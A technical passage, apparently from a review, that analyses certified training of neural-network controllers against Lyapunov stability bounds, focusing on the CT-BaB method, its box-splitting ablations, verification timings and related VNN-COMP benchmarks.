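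CROWN then gives a lower and an upper bound for every entry of A over a box of states. Let A_c contain the midpoints and A_r the half-widths. The largest eigenvalue that the symmetric part of any such matrix can have is attained at one of the matrices A_c + D A_r D, where D is diagonal with entries 1 or −1. With ten state variables, this leaves 1,024 matrices to check instead of the more than 10³⁰ combinations of extreme entries. If μ is the largest eigenvalue found and m is a certified upper bound on the eigenvalues of M, the loss is

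L = σ(μ) + σ(m − b).

The second term and the lower limit a, which is built into M, together fix the scale of M. A loss of zero proves contraction on the box.

They tested this on a quadrotor with ten state variables and two networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They began training on a region 1 percent as wide as the final one and widened it by another 1 percent of the final width each time the loss reached zero. At every stage they split the region into 100 boxes along the roll and pitch angles only. The 10,479 steps took 644 seconds on a desktop graphics card. The final region spans 20 units of distance along each axis and 22.5 degrees of roll and pitch in either direction.

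By comparison, the eight-dimensional Lyapunov proof by Shi and colleagues took billions of boxes. Part of the difference probably comes from the condition, since A does not vanish at an equilibrium and the margin there can be positive. The task here is also easier in that the commands have no limits, so no motor saturates, and the proof does not show that trajectories stay in the region. In simulation, some trajectories left the region and then returned.

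Harapanahalli and colleagues say their training optimises "directly against the overestimation error". Their loss contains only the certified bound, with no separate term for that error. Gradient descent can lower the bound by reducing either the true maximum or the overestimation. Without an ablation, their experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from tighter bounds and how much from stronger contraction.

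### Penalising the looseness itself

A separate term would make the distinction explicit. For a box with certified bound U on the violation g, and a state x̂ in the box that an attack or sampling has found, the penalty is

P = U − g(x̂).

Since g(x̂) cannot exceed the true maximum, P is at least as large as the looseness, and equals it if x̂ is the worst state. The gradient of P is the gradient of U minus that of g(x̂), so the two largely cancel for changes that move the bound and the function together. With CROWN, the remaining gradient acts on the weights that set the input ranges of nonlinear operations. It can shift a bias until a ReLU no longer switches within the box, or shrink the weights leading into that ReLU. IBP-R's penalty on switching ReLUs has much the same effect.

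Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, tested a penalty of this kind on image classifiers. They set x̂ to the input where the linear bound is worst, which the bound calculation provides without an attack. They warn that the gap can shrink while the bound gets worse, so they add the penalty to a loss on the bound instead of replacing that loss. A second penalty, which compares each neuron's value in the relaxation with its real value at the same input, worked better. Both penalties raised certified accuracy in all their experiments.

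The other approach is to penalise the width of an output enclosure, which needs no attack. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, enclose a classifier's outputs in a zonotope, the set of all points c + Gβ where each entry of β lies between −1 and 1. Each column of G describes how the outputs move with one uncertain quantity, either an input or the error of a linear approximation. With n outputs and input radius ε, their loss is

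L = (1 − τ) L_centre + (τ/ε) ‖G‖/n,

where L_centre is the ordinary loss at c, and ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the last layer has weights W and receives a zonotope with matrix G₀, then G = WG₀, and the gradient of ‖G‖ with respect to W is WG₀G₀ᵀ/‖G‖. Each step therefore shrinks W mainly in the directions in which the incoming set is wide. The L1 weight penalty of Yang and colleagues has no such preference.

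On MNIST at radius 0.1, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of images that a single zonotope pass could verify from 89.4 to 94.0 percent and reduced standard accuracy from 98.9 to 97.6 percent. At τ = 0.3, the verified share fell to 88.9 percent. The size of an enclosure only roughly predicts what a verifier can prove. In the main comparison on MNIST, the output sets were less than half as large as with IBP training, but the verified shares were almost equal, at 95.9 and 95.6 percent. In one comparison of certified training methods, Mao and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose steadily as propagation tightness fell.

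### Controllers that hardly react

The width of an enclosure includes the real variation of the output as well as the looseness, so it is zero for a constant network, which as a controller would ignore the state. The earlier example with x′ = x + 0.5u and u = −kx shows which quantities favor such a controller. The table covers the box from 0.5 to 1 and gains k from 0 to 2.

| Quantity minimised | Value | Best k |
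|---|---|---|
| Interval bound on D | 0.55 − 0.25k | 2 |
| Interval bound minus true maximum | 0.45 + 0.25k up to k = 0.2, then 0.5 | 0 |
| Width of the command | 0.5k | 0 |
| Width of the next state, with intervals | 0.5 + 0.25k | 0 |
| Width of the next state, with linear bounds | 0.5 − 0.25k | 2 |

The looseness penalty alone has no gradient for k between 0.2 and 2, and below 0.2 it lowers k until the controller does nothing. Adding this penalty to the bound does no harm here, but adding the width of the command with a weight above 0.5 outweighs the bound's gradient and drives k to zero.

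Penalising the width of the bounds on the next state favours a useful controller only if the bounds preserve the cancellation between the motor and the physics. Even then, the penalty does not depend on where the state goes. For example, the command u = 2 − 2x gives zero width but sends every state to 1 instead of the target, 0. The loss therefore needs another term that rewards reaching the target.

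*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train controllers whose measurements have an error of up to ε. Training encloses all commands that such an error could cause, and maximises the expected reward minus (η/ε) ln(width of this set), where η sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm makes the trivial solution, a constant controller, especially attractive. For u = −kx with k > 0, the width is 2εk and the derivative of its logarithm is 1/k, so the penalty pushes k towards zero more strongly as k shrinks. The objective becomes infinite at k = 0, so only the starting weights and the local gradient of the reward keep training away from a constant controller.

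The controllers still did their tasks. Wendl and colleagues could verify them for measurement errors up to nine times as large as those for ordinarily trained controllers. Three kinds of training on attacks did not produce this improvement. For one navigation task, the penalty cut verification time from 423 to 2 seconds with the tool CORA and from 130 to 21 seconds with CROWN-Reach, and two other tools could verify only the controller trained with the penalty. Training with the penalty took less than twice as long as ordinary training. It also made the controllers more cautious. For example, a quadrotor that moves only vertically climbed more slowly and reached its goal later.

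These proofs used reachability analysis, which encloses all states the system can reach within a fixed time, and did not involve a Lyapunov function. Zhu et al. and Koller et al. tested their penalties only on classifiers. None of the three groups applied its penalty to a Lyapunov condition, so the effect on the number of boxes there is unknown. Of the penalties meant to tighten bounds, only the L1 weight penalty has been used with Lyapunov conditions, and its effect was not tested separately. CT-BaB trains on a Lyapunov condition, but it minimises the certified bound and has no separate term for looseness.

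## Training against the bounds while splitting the state space: CT-BaB

CT-BaB trains on boxes that together cover the region of interest, instead of on single states. Each training step computes a certified bound on g for a batch of boxes and changes the weights of the controller and V to lower these bounds. Where a bound stays above zero, training cuts the box in two, so the boxes become smallest where the condition is hardest to prove. Shi and colleagues posted a first version in November 2024 that handled only state feedback. A revision a year later added output feedback and two more systems, and the final paper appeared at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026.

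### The loss on a batch of boxes

Number the boxes in a batch by k. Let Uₖ be the certified bound on g over box k, and x̂ₖ the worst state that a PGD attack finds in that box. The loss is

L = mean σ(Uₖ + ε) + λ max σ(g(x̂ₖ) + ε) + L_region,

where σ is the ReLU, the mean and the maximum run over the boxes, ε is a small margin and λ = 0.0001.

The margin ε, which was 0.01 in the first version and 0.0001 in the revised one, does not enforce a margin in the decrease condition. Inside the claimed region g is never below zero, so a box that reaches into the region adds at least ε to the loss, whatever the weights. Once the bound on the decrease condition is negative there, its ReLU outputs zero and passes no gradient. The loss used for image classifiers, by contrast, keeps decreasing as the margin grows, even after the proof succeeds. To require a margin in the decrease itself, an implementer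 would have to add ε inside that ReLU, but no controller could satisfy that requirement close to the target.

The attack term matters despite its small weight of 0.0001, because the maximum puts all of that weight on a single state. In a batch of 30,000 boxes, the mean gives each bound a weight of about 0.00003, so the worst violation found counts about three times as much as one box's bound. The attack takes ten steps in each box, with a step size of a quarter of the box's size. Shi and colleagues include it because removing violations is easier than proving that none exist, so training removes most real counterexamples early on. The term also matters for boxes that training never certifies, because the final verifier can prove such a box by splitting it further only if the condition holds there.

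An implementation also has to handle successor states that leave the region of interest. V is also defined outside this region, and training could make its values there small. A step out of the region would then seem to satisfy the decrease condition, which would hide part of the violation. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues treat V(x′) as at least ρ + ε whenever x′ lies outside the region.

### Keeping the claimed region large

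The first two terms alone would let training shrink the region to almost nothing. Since g is the minimum of two entries, training can make a failing box pass either by making V fall fast enough or by raising V above ρ. Suppose that on a box near the edge of the region, the bound on ρ − V is 0.03 and the bound on the violation is 0.2. Raising V by 0.03 is enough to move the box out of the region and make it pass, with no change to the controller. The boxes further in then become the new edge. Scaling V up shrinks the whole region at once. Multiplying a quadratic V by 10 divides the volume of its sublevel set by 1,000 in six dimensions and by 10,000 in eight.

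L_region counteracts this. At each step, training draws as many random states zᵢ from the region of interest as there are boxes in the batch, and computes the share of them with V below ρ. If this share has reached a chosen target r, the term is zero. Otherwise it is

L_region = 0.1 × mean σ(V(zᵢ) − ρ + ε),

which lowers V at every sampled state outside the region or right at its edge.

Both versions of the paper print the formula with the signs of ρ and ε reversed, as σ(V(zᵢ) + ρ − ε). This appears to be a slip, because the text describes a penalty on samples with V above ρ − ε. With ρ = 1, a state with V = 0.5 is well inside the region and should get no penalty, but the printed formula gives it a penalty of about 1.5. Since V is never negative, the printed penalty would apply to every sample, including those next to the target, where lowering V does not enlarge the region.

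Training keeps ρ fixed at 1. In the revised version, r is the only setting tuned for each system. It is set as large as training allows, which is between 0.6 and 0.9 for the pendulum and the path-tracking vehicle with state feedback, and 0.1 for the other systems. On the six-dimensional quadrotor, the region apparently never reached a share of 0.1 of the box. Its certified volume of 54.39 is at most about 2 percent of the box. Shi and colleagues lowered ρ to 0.9 for the quadrotor's final verification, but the share would have been below 3 percent even at ρ = 1. L_region was therefore still active when training ended, and the balance between this term and the bounds determined the region's size.

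Yang and colleagues also used a term to enlarge the region, but they chose its candidate states using a linear controller (LQR), whereas CT-BaB needs only random samples. In the first version, Shi and colleagues also started all training from random weights, which they regard as an advantage over counterexample-guided methods. Li and colleagues agree that those methods typically need specially designed initial weights. Neither group tested which part of CT-BaB lets training work from random weights.

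### Choosing which boxes to cut, and where

Training starts from a grid. If the region of interest runs from lᵢ to hᵢ in coordinate i, the grid divides this range into

mᵢ = ⌈(hᵢ − lᵢ)/s⌉

equal pieces, where the brackets mean rounding up and s is the largest width allowed. In the first version, Shi and colleagues choose s so that the initial boxes fill one to two batches. For the pendulum this gives 58,080 boxes, one fewer than 241², and for the path-tracking vehicle 40,400, one fewer than 201². These numbers suggest that the code leaves out one box at the target, where the decrease condition has no margin.

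The first 100 steps train on this grid without any splitting. After that, training alternates between lowering the bounds and cutting boxes. In the first version it cuts the failing boxes of each batch, and in the revised version it does so after each epoch, meaning one pass through all the boxes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Select every box with Uₖ > 0.
2. For each coordinate j, cut the box in half along j and compute the loss of both halves.
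3. Choose the coordinate for which the two losses have the smallest sum.
4. Remove the box from the training set and add its two halves.

The two halves together cover the same states as the original box, so splitting never changes which states the training set covers. The number of boxes can at most double in one epoch. The revised version also allows a limit on the number of boxes, in case memory runs out, but the experiments never reached it.

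A cut along coordinate j should be at the midpoint (lⱼ + hⱼ)/2 of the box. The first version has this formula, but the revised version omits the division by two. Taken literally, the revised formula would cut a range from 0.5 to 1 at 1.5, which is outside the box. The mistake is easy to overlook in a test because both formulas give zero for a range centred on zero.

Trying every coordinate takes 2d bounds per failing box, or 12 for the six-dimensional quadrotor and 16 for the eight-dimensional one. A GPU can compute them in parallel. The two rules commonly used in α,β-CROWN need no additional bounds. One halves the widest edge, and the other the edge along which the current linear bound varies most. But a linear bound can vary along a coordinate without being loose there. Suppose we want to show that

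q(x, y) = −0.5 − ReLU(2x − 1) − y

is at most zero for x from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 4. CROWN uses slope 1 for the ReLU's lower line and gets the bound 0.5 − 2x − y, which reaches 0.5 at x = y = 0. This bound varies by 2 along x and by 4 along y, and y is also the wider edge, so both of the verifier's rules cut y. The half with small y still has a bound of 0.5. Cutting x at 0.5 puts the kink of the ReLU on the boundary between the halves, which makes both bounds exact at −0.5 and proves the claim. The sum of the losses is smaller for this cut, so CT-BaB chooses it.

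Li and colleagues' tutorial describes certified training with splitting but uses the verifier's rules to choose which coordinate to split. A reader who implements it will therefore get a different algorithm from CT-BaB, and in the ablation below, the widest-edge rule failed.

### CROWN for g, intervals inside the networks

CROWN gets the tightest input ranges for the ReLUs by running its backward pass again from each one, but this would take a lot of computation during training. The pendulum's controller has three hidden layers of 8 neurons, and V has hidden layers of 16, 16 and 8. Since g contains V at both x and x′, it has 104 hidden neurons in total, and each needs a range for each of the 30,000 boxes in every step. Shi and colleagues instead get these ranges by passing intervals forward through the networks, then compute the bound on g with a backward CROWN pass.

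Shi and colleagues suggest that using intervals for the hidden layers may also make optimisation easier, citing Jovanović and colleagues' work on image classifiers. Intervals keep the jumps and high sensitivity of CROWN's bounds out of the input ranges. Both remain in the final pass, which still chooses a slope for each ReLU. Shi and colleagues did not compare training with the two kinds of range, so this benefit is a conjecture for controllers.

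How much the intervals loosen the bound depends on the network. The quadrotor's state-feedback controller has a single hidden layer of 8 neurons. Each neuron's input is a linear function of the state in which every coordinate occurs once, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range over a box. V is quadratic and has no hidden neurons, so the shortcut doesn't widen any hidden neuron's range for this system. In the pendulum's networks, ranges widen from layer to layer, and more ReLUs appear to switch within a box than really do.

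Shi and colleagues present the method as reducing the discrepancy between training and verification, but some discrepancy remains. The final verifier can optimise the slopes of the lower lines for each box and compute tighter input ranges, and by default it splits boxes by different rules. These differences don't matter for a box that passes in training, because any valid bound at or below zero proves the condition for the current weights. But a box that fails in training may pass easily in the verifier. In that case, training keeps changing the weights to satisfy a condition the verifier could already prove, which may worsen control performance or shrink the region.

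### Small networks and millions of boxes

Each batch has 30,000 boxes. In the revised version, the learning rate is 0.005 and training takes at most 15,000 steps, though smaller systems finish much sooner. The table shows how the training set grew in those experiments and the share of boxes that passed at the end of training without further splitting.

| System | Dimensions | Boxes at the start | Boxes at the end | Passing at the end |
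|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 58,080 | 68,686 | over 99.99% |
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 2 | 58,080 | 2,286,676 | 99.91% |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 40,400 | 596,100 | 98.4% |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 2 | 40,400 | 1,325,095 | 99.6% |
| Pendulum, angle measured only | 4 | 19,200 | 3,411,802 | 99.7% |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 12,480 | 3,795,905 | 99.95% |
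| Model aircraft | 6 | 46,336 | 18,977,973 | 95.6% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 46,336 | 29,015,573 | 95.6% |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 44,032 | 20,448,758 | 94.0% |

On the six-dimensional quadrotor, the number of boxes grew by a factor of 626, to 29 million. The controller has only 74 weights and biases and the matrix in V has 36 entries, so training adjusts about 110 numbers to satisfy the bounds on all these boxes. Storing the boxes takes about 1.4 gigabytes in single precision. One pass through the final set takes 967 steps, so even the full 15,000 steps would cover it fewer than 16 times. Most of the smallest boxes therefore take part in only a few gradient steps. Shi and colleagues trained each of the first version's controllers on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018.

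The required rate of decrease κ is also very small. In the first version it is 0.001 for the pendulum and the path-tracking vehicle, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. This guarantees only that V halves every 693 steps, or about 35 seconds for the pendulum, although the real decrease may be much faster. For the quadrotor, κ is 0, so the condition only requires that V not rise. This keeps the state inside the region but doesn't prove that it reaches the target. Convergence also requires V to strictly decrease everywhere except at the target, which is proven only where the certified bound on V(x′) − V(x) is below zero.

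### Starting the verifier from the training boxes

At the end of training, up to 6 percent of the boxes still fail. α,β-CROWN normally starts from the whole region of interest and splits it by its own rules, which would repeat much of the splitting and produce different boxes. The revised version therefore exports the training boxes and loads them into a modified α,β-CROWN as regions already split. Shi and colleagues call this training-aware verification, and it shortened the final proof on every system.

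Loading the boxes doesn't weaken the proof as long as they cover every state the proof is meant to include, because the verifier computes new bounds for all of them. The bounds from training may no longer hold, since the weights kept changing afterward. A box that passed ten steps before the end of training may fail with the final weights, in which case the verifier splits it like any other failing box.

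The boxes that fail can still need a lot of further splitting. On the six-dimensional quadrotor, 4.4 percent of the boxes, or about 1.3 million, failed at the end of training. α,β-CROWN visited 154 million boxes to finish the proof, or about 120 per failing box. Halving all six edges of a box in succession creates 126 smaller boxes, counting the intermediate ones, so on average the verifier had to halve each edge about once more. On the eight-dimensional quadrotor, it visited about 2,200 boxes per failing box, more than the 510 created by halving all eight edges once.

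### What happens without adaptive splitting

For the first version, Shi and colleagues tested the splitting rule on the six-dimensional quadrotor by comparing the default method with two variants. One started from a much finer grid and never split a box during training. The other split failing boxes during training but always cut the widest edge. In the table, "possibly inside" refers to boxes not shown by the bounds to lie entirely outside the claimed region.

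| Variant | Boxes at the end | Passing, all boxes | Passing, possibly inside | Region volume | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34,092,930 | 88.18% | 86.95% | 54.39 | yes |
| Fixed fine grid | 64,916,160 | 99.95% | 38.29% | 0.08 | no |
| Widest edge | 20,477,068 | 90.05% | 55.62% | 0.0095 | no |

For the two variants that failed, the volume is for a candidate region that the verifier could not certify. Both had almost no region left. With the fixed grid, 99.95 percent of the boxes passed, but almost all of them only because V was above ρ. The percentages imply that only about 50,000 of the 65 million boxes were possibly inside the region, and most of those failed. In the default run, about 31 million of the 34 million boxes were possibly inside. An implementer who monitored only the overall share of passing boxes would have ranked the fixed grid first.

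Using nearly twice as many boxes did not help, because 65 million boxes in six dimensions amount to only about 20 pieces per coordinate. Where the grid was too coarse for the bounds to pass, training could still lower the loss by raising V. When Shi and colleagues gave more weight to the term that keeps the region large, training failed to converge and attacks found many counterexamples.

The widest-edge variant also splits failing boxes during training, so its result shows that the choice of coordinate matters. On this system, its rule compares metres, radians and metres per second as plain numbers, so a change of units would change which edge it cuts. The initial grid has the same problem because it uses one maximum width for all coordinates, but CT-BaB can correct this later by cutting along the coordinate that lowers the loss most. Shi and colleagues did not test a rule that measures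 each edge relative to the region of interest, nor the sensitivity rule that Li and colleagues often prefer. The ablation covers a single system, with one result for each variant. However, the failed variants' candidate regions are hundreds to thousands of times smaller than the default one, a gap that random variation between runs would not easily explain.

### Splitting activations for larger systems

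None of the systems has more than eight dimensions, which Shi and colleagues call a limitation of their work. In 20 dimensions, halving every edge of a failing box once would produce more than a million boxes. Many of these cuts can be avoided if only a few coordinates make the bounds loose, but in a closed loop many coordinates often do, because the controller combines all of them in each command. Searching for the best cut also requires more computation as the dimension grows, with 40 bounds to compute per failing box in 20 dimensions.

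Shi and colleagues propose splitting activations during training, as verifiers for image classifiers do. When a ReLU switches within a box, such a verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero, instead of halving the box. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case. The quadrotor's controller has 8 hidden neurons, so there are at most 256 combinations of cases. This limit depends on the size of the network, not on the dimension of the state. A larger system would probably need a larger network, but the verifier only has to split the ReLUs that switch within a given box and loosen its bounds.

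Even when every ReLU is fixed, the linear bounds on the sines and products in the quadrotor's equations of motion stay loose on a wide box. According to Li and colleagues, GenBaB extends splitting from ReLUs to such operations by dividing the range of their inputs, for instance the angle that enters a sine. For each part of the range, the verifier optimises additional variables that bring the constraint on the activation into the bound on the output. Together with the corresponding method for ReLUs, this can complete a proof without splitting the input box.

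These cases would be harder to store during training than boxes. A box contains the same states whatever the weights are, but the set of states for which a neuron's input is positive changes with every gradient step. The two cases would still cover the whole box, but a case that was difficult when it was created might soon contain no states. The additional variables for each of millions of cases would also need more optimisation steps whenever the weights change.

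## What CT-BaB gained, and how much of it is due to the bounds

CT-BaB certified larger regions than attack-based training on every system where the two can be compared, and verification usually took less time. CT-BaB and the attack-based method of Yang and colleagues use the same systems, stability condition and network architectures, and α,β-CROWN completes the proofs for both. But Shi and colleagues changed more than the loss, and the verifier improved between the two sets of measurements.

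### Verification time, region size and total time

The table covers the five systems for which Shi and colleagues timed both methods from start to finish. "Boxes loaded" means the verifier started from the boxes left over from training. Each total is the training time plus the verification time, and CT-BaB's total uses the verification time with boxes loaded.

| System | Method | Training | Verification | Boxes loaded | Total | Region volume |
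|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | Yang and colleagues | 8.4 min | 33 s | – | 8.9 min | 239.04 |
| | CT-BaB | 1.7 min | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 1.7 min | 505.4 |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | Yang and colleagues | 12.4 min | 39 s | – | 13.1 min | 18.27 |
| | CT-BaB | 3.3 min | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 min | 20.79 |
| Pendulum, angle measured only | Yang and colleagues | 7.3 min | 94 s | – | 8.8 min | 6.26 |
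| | CT-BaB | 11.8 min | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 11.9 min | 12.23 |
| Planar quadrotor | Yang and colleagues | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | – | 1.24 h | 3.29 |
| | CT-BaB | 1.5 h | 144 s | 49 s | 1.51 h | 54.39 |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | Yang and colleagues | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | – | 9.02 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| | CT-BaB | 2.0 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 2.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Shi and colleagues estimate the volumes by laying a grid over the box-shaped region of interest, finding the share of grid points inside the certified region, and multiplying that share by the volume of the box. On the pendulum with a strong motor, the certified share of the box rose from 41 to 88 percent. In higher dimensions, volume grows much faster than width. The lidar quadrotor's region grew 164-fold in volume, which in eight dimensions is equivalent to becoming about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. It still fills only about 0.1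 percent of the box.

The other four systems have no complete timings for attack-based training. CT-BaB enlarged the pendulum's region from 187.2 to 457.9 with a weaker motor, and the vehicle's from 10.53 to 14.03 with a narrow steering limit. For the cart with a pole, the only earlier network, by Wu and colleagues, has a region of 0.037 that took 2.2 minutes to verify. CT-BaB's region of 1.35 took 68 seconds, or 2.7 seconds with the boxes loaded. The six-dimensional aircraft has no valid earlier result. CT-BaB trained a model for it in an hour, and the verifier certified the model in 109 seconds, or 16 seconds with the boxes loaded.

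Attack-based training had the lower total time on two of the five systems in the table. On the state-feedback quadrotor, CT-BaB took about 82 minutes longer to train and about 65 minutes less to verify. CT-BaB would have the lower total if the designer had to verify the same network twice, as happens when searching for ρ by bisection. A second 1.1-hour verification would bring the attack-based total to about 2.3 hours, while a second verification with CT-BaB would add less than a minute. However, Shi and colleagues raised the target share r for each system as far as training would allow, and each value they tried required another training run. The totals include neither repeated verification nor these extra training runs.

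On the lidar quadrotor, CT-BaB saves total time only if the verifier loads the boxes. Without them, the verifier reached its 12-hour limit, so training and verification together would have taken more than 14 hours, compared with 9.02 hours for the attack-trained network. Shi and colleagues consider this reasonable given how much larger their region is. They may be right, but there is still no evidence that their network is easier to verify than the attack-trained one at the same region size.

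### Where the factor of 80 comes from

Shi and colleagues report that verification of the state-feedback quadrotor became 80 times faster, from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds. In the first version of the paper, a year earlier, Shi and colleagues had reported 11.5 minutes, with the same region volume of 54.39. The factor of 80 is therefore the product of three smaller ones:

- 5.7, from 1.1 hours to 11.5 minutes, for replacing attack-based training with the first version of CT-BaB;
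- 4.8, from 11.5 minutes to 144 seconds, for whatever changed between the two versions of the paper;
- 2.9, from 144 to 49 seconds, for loading the training boxes.

The effect of loading is the easiest to interpret, because the network is the same with and without it. On the eight systems where both runs finished, loading made verification between 3 and 25 times faster. Part of the speedup on the smallest systems may come from how the runs were timed. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, measured α,β-CROWN's startup at 6.0 seconds on the competition's machines, so a time of 1.8 seconds for a complete proof probably excludes at least some of the startup.

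However, loading a partition does not require bounds in the loss. Any procedure that produces a good partition of the state space would allow it. For instance, Yang and colleagues verify one network at many thresholds when they search for ρ, and each run could start from the boxes of the previous one.

The factor of 4.8 is harder to explain because the evidence conflicts on whether the network was retrained. In the revised version, Shi and colleagues trained with a smaller ε and ended with 29.0 million boxes instead of 34.1 million, and 96 percent of the boxes passed instead of 88 percent. This suggests a new network with tighter bounds. But the region volume is the same to four digits in both versions, which is unlikely for a new network, and the volume did change on each of the other four systems that appear in both versions. If the network is the old one, the whole factor must come from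 the verifier, its settings or its hardware.

The hardware or software seems to have changed between the paper's two versions. In the first version, verification took 26 to 32 seconds on each of the four small systems, which Shi and colleagues attributed to α,β-CROWN's startup and poor use of the GPU. In the revised version, it took 12 to 19 seconds, excluding loading time. Training time for the pendulum with a strong motor also fell from 6 to 1.7 minutes, although training ended with the same number of boxes. For the first version, they verified their networks on an RTX A6000, the GPU model that Yang and colleagues had used, but in the revised version they name neither the GPU nor the release of α,β-CROWN.

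The attack-based verification times, by contrast, are the same in both versions and come from the early 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues. The revised comparison is therefore probably between a newer verifier and an older one, and the 80-fold and 11-fold speedups include that difference.

In the 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues write that certified training makes the quadrotor's network "5 times faster to verify", but they don't show how they got this figure. The revised measurements would imply a factor of 27 without loading and 80 with it, whereas 1.1 hours against 11.5 minutes gives 5.7, and the abstract of the first version has "more than 5X". The tutorial's figure most likely comes from that version.

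The older figure is the better estimate of what the change in training achieved, because it involves no loading and both measurements used the same GPU model, but it comes from only one system. On the four small systems, the first version's verification times were close to Yang and colleagues' (26 to 32 seconds, compared with 25 to 39), because startup accounted for so much of the time in both.

### What else changed in training

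We cannot credit even the factor of 5.7 to the bounds alone, because CT-BaB differs from the method of Yang and colleagues in at least five other ways.

To enlarge the region, CT-BaB's training term uses random states, whereas the earlier method's term used candidates chosen with a linear controller. This change could account for much of the growth in volume. On the pendulum with a strong motor, where control is easy almost everywhere, the candidates may have limited the earlier region to 41 percent of the box.

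CT-BaB also searches for violations more thoroughly, running a separate attack in each of the 30,000 boxes in a batch. Li and colleagues point out that counterexamples are easier to find in smaller boxes, which would help even if training ignored the bounds.

CT-BaB also trained for longer than the attack-based method, about 11 times as long on the state-feedback quadrotor and 16 times as long on the lidar quadrotor. Yang and colleagues might have reached a larger region with the same amount of training, although their loss has no gradient from the stability condition once the attacks stop finding violations.

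Shi and colleagues also initialised the first version's networks with random weights, whereas they describe earlier methods, including that of Yang and colleagues, as starting from a linear controller. The starting point can affect which controller and V training produces, and therefore the region. CT-BaB's loss also has no L1 penalty on the weights. If that penalty tightened the bounds for Yang and colleagues, leaving it out should have made CT-BaB's networks harder to verify.

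The bounds still seem the most likely reason for the faster proof on the quadrotor. A larger region normally makes verification harder, since the decrease condition has to hold at more states. More attacks remove violations, but they do not reward a margin or tight bounds. The case that the bounds also enlarged the region is much weaker, because the new region term and the longer training could have done that without any bounds in the loss.

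### The missing experiment

Settling the question would require running the same pipeline without the certified term, keeping the boxes, attacks, region term, initial weights and number of steps the same. Training would still compute the bounds to decide which boxes to split and where, but it would not pass gradients through them. The weight on the attack term would also have to rise from 0.0001, or the region term, with its weight of 0.1, would dominate.

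The same release of α,β-CROWN would then verify both networks, with and without loading the boxes. The bounds would explain the gain if the network trained without the certified term took much longer to verify than the other, and the partition and denser attacks would explain it if the two took about as long.

The regions should also have the same volume. This is easy to arrange for the quadrotors because V is quadratic, so the region's volume in six dimensions grows with the cube of the threshold ρ as long as the region lies inside the box. Dividing CT-BaB's ρ by about 2.5 would therefore shrink its region to a volume of 3.29, the volume Yang and colleagues certified. Verifying CT-BaB's controller at that threshold would show how much time certified training saves for equal volumes.

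Neither version of the paper contains such a comparison. The ablation in the first version changed how training splits the boxes, but all three variants minimised certified bounds.

Two other checks would take less compute because they need no training. The first is to run the current α,β-CROWN on Yang and colleagues' published quadrotor networks, which would remove the difference in verifiers. The second is to compute bounds for the attack-trained quadrotor network on CT-BaB's final 29 million boxes, 95.6 percent of which pass on CT-BaB's own network. If a much lower share passed on the attack-trained network, counting only boxes that might lie inside its region, that would be direct evidence that certified training tightened the bounds or increased the margin.

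### Lyapunov problems in the verification competition

A competition avoids some of these problems by running every tool on hardware of equal cost. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has included Lyapunov problems since 2024, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed all of them.

The first benchmark, LSNC, uses the two quadrotors of Yang and colleagues. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes each instance as a randomly chosen part of the original region of interest. The time limit is 100 seconds for the state-feedback quadrotor and 200 seconds for the one with lidar. The full proofs took 1.1 and 8.9 hours, whereas a solved instance shows only that the condition holds on one part of the region. The models also contain the physics, so a tool has to bound sines and products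 as well as neurons.

In 2025, LSNC-ReLU replaced it. LSNC-ReLU takes its controller and V from CT-BaB and uses a small ReLU network in place of the physics, for 275 parameters in total. Each instance requires a proof on a ring of states where V lies between two random values c₁ and c₂. If c₁ is above zero, the ring excludes the neighbourhood of the target, where proofs are hardest because the margin vanishes. Ladner and colleagues kept the benchmark for 2026.

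Replacing the sines should have let more tools attempt the problem, since nearly all tools handle ReLUs. Yet fewer than half of the participating teams voted for LSNC-ReLU in 2025, so it went in the extended track. According to the teams' own lists in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, entered it. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, entered only the regular track.

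The scoring also limits what the competition can show about Lyapunov problems. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer within the time limit, with no bonus for speed, and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100. With two entrants, a tool can score 100 by solving every instance or by solving only a few more than the other tool. α,β-CROWN won the regular track in 2025 with 1,566.9 points to NeuralSAT's 1,430.2, but those totals include no Lyapunov problems.

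Rounding causes a further difficulty, particularly in Lyapunov problems, because a state may violate a condition on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues scored the regular track twice, once accepting only exact counterexamples and once allowing an error of 10⁻⁶. The tolerance raised the number of answers counted as wrong from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, while α,β-CROWN had none either way. Near the target, V can fall by less than 10⁻⁶ in a step, so even a small tolerance may make a true decrease look like a violation.

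Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample now refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the condition with no tolerance when the organisers run the network themselves. A tool whose counterexample misses by up to 10⁻⁴ still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved the condition holds.

### Clip-and-Verify and GenBaB

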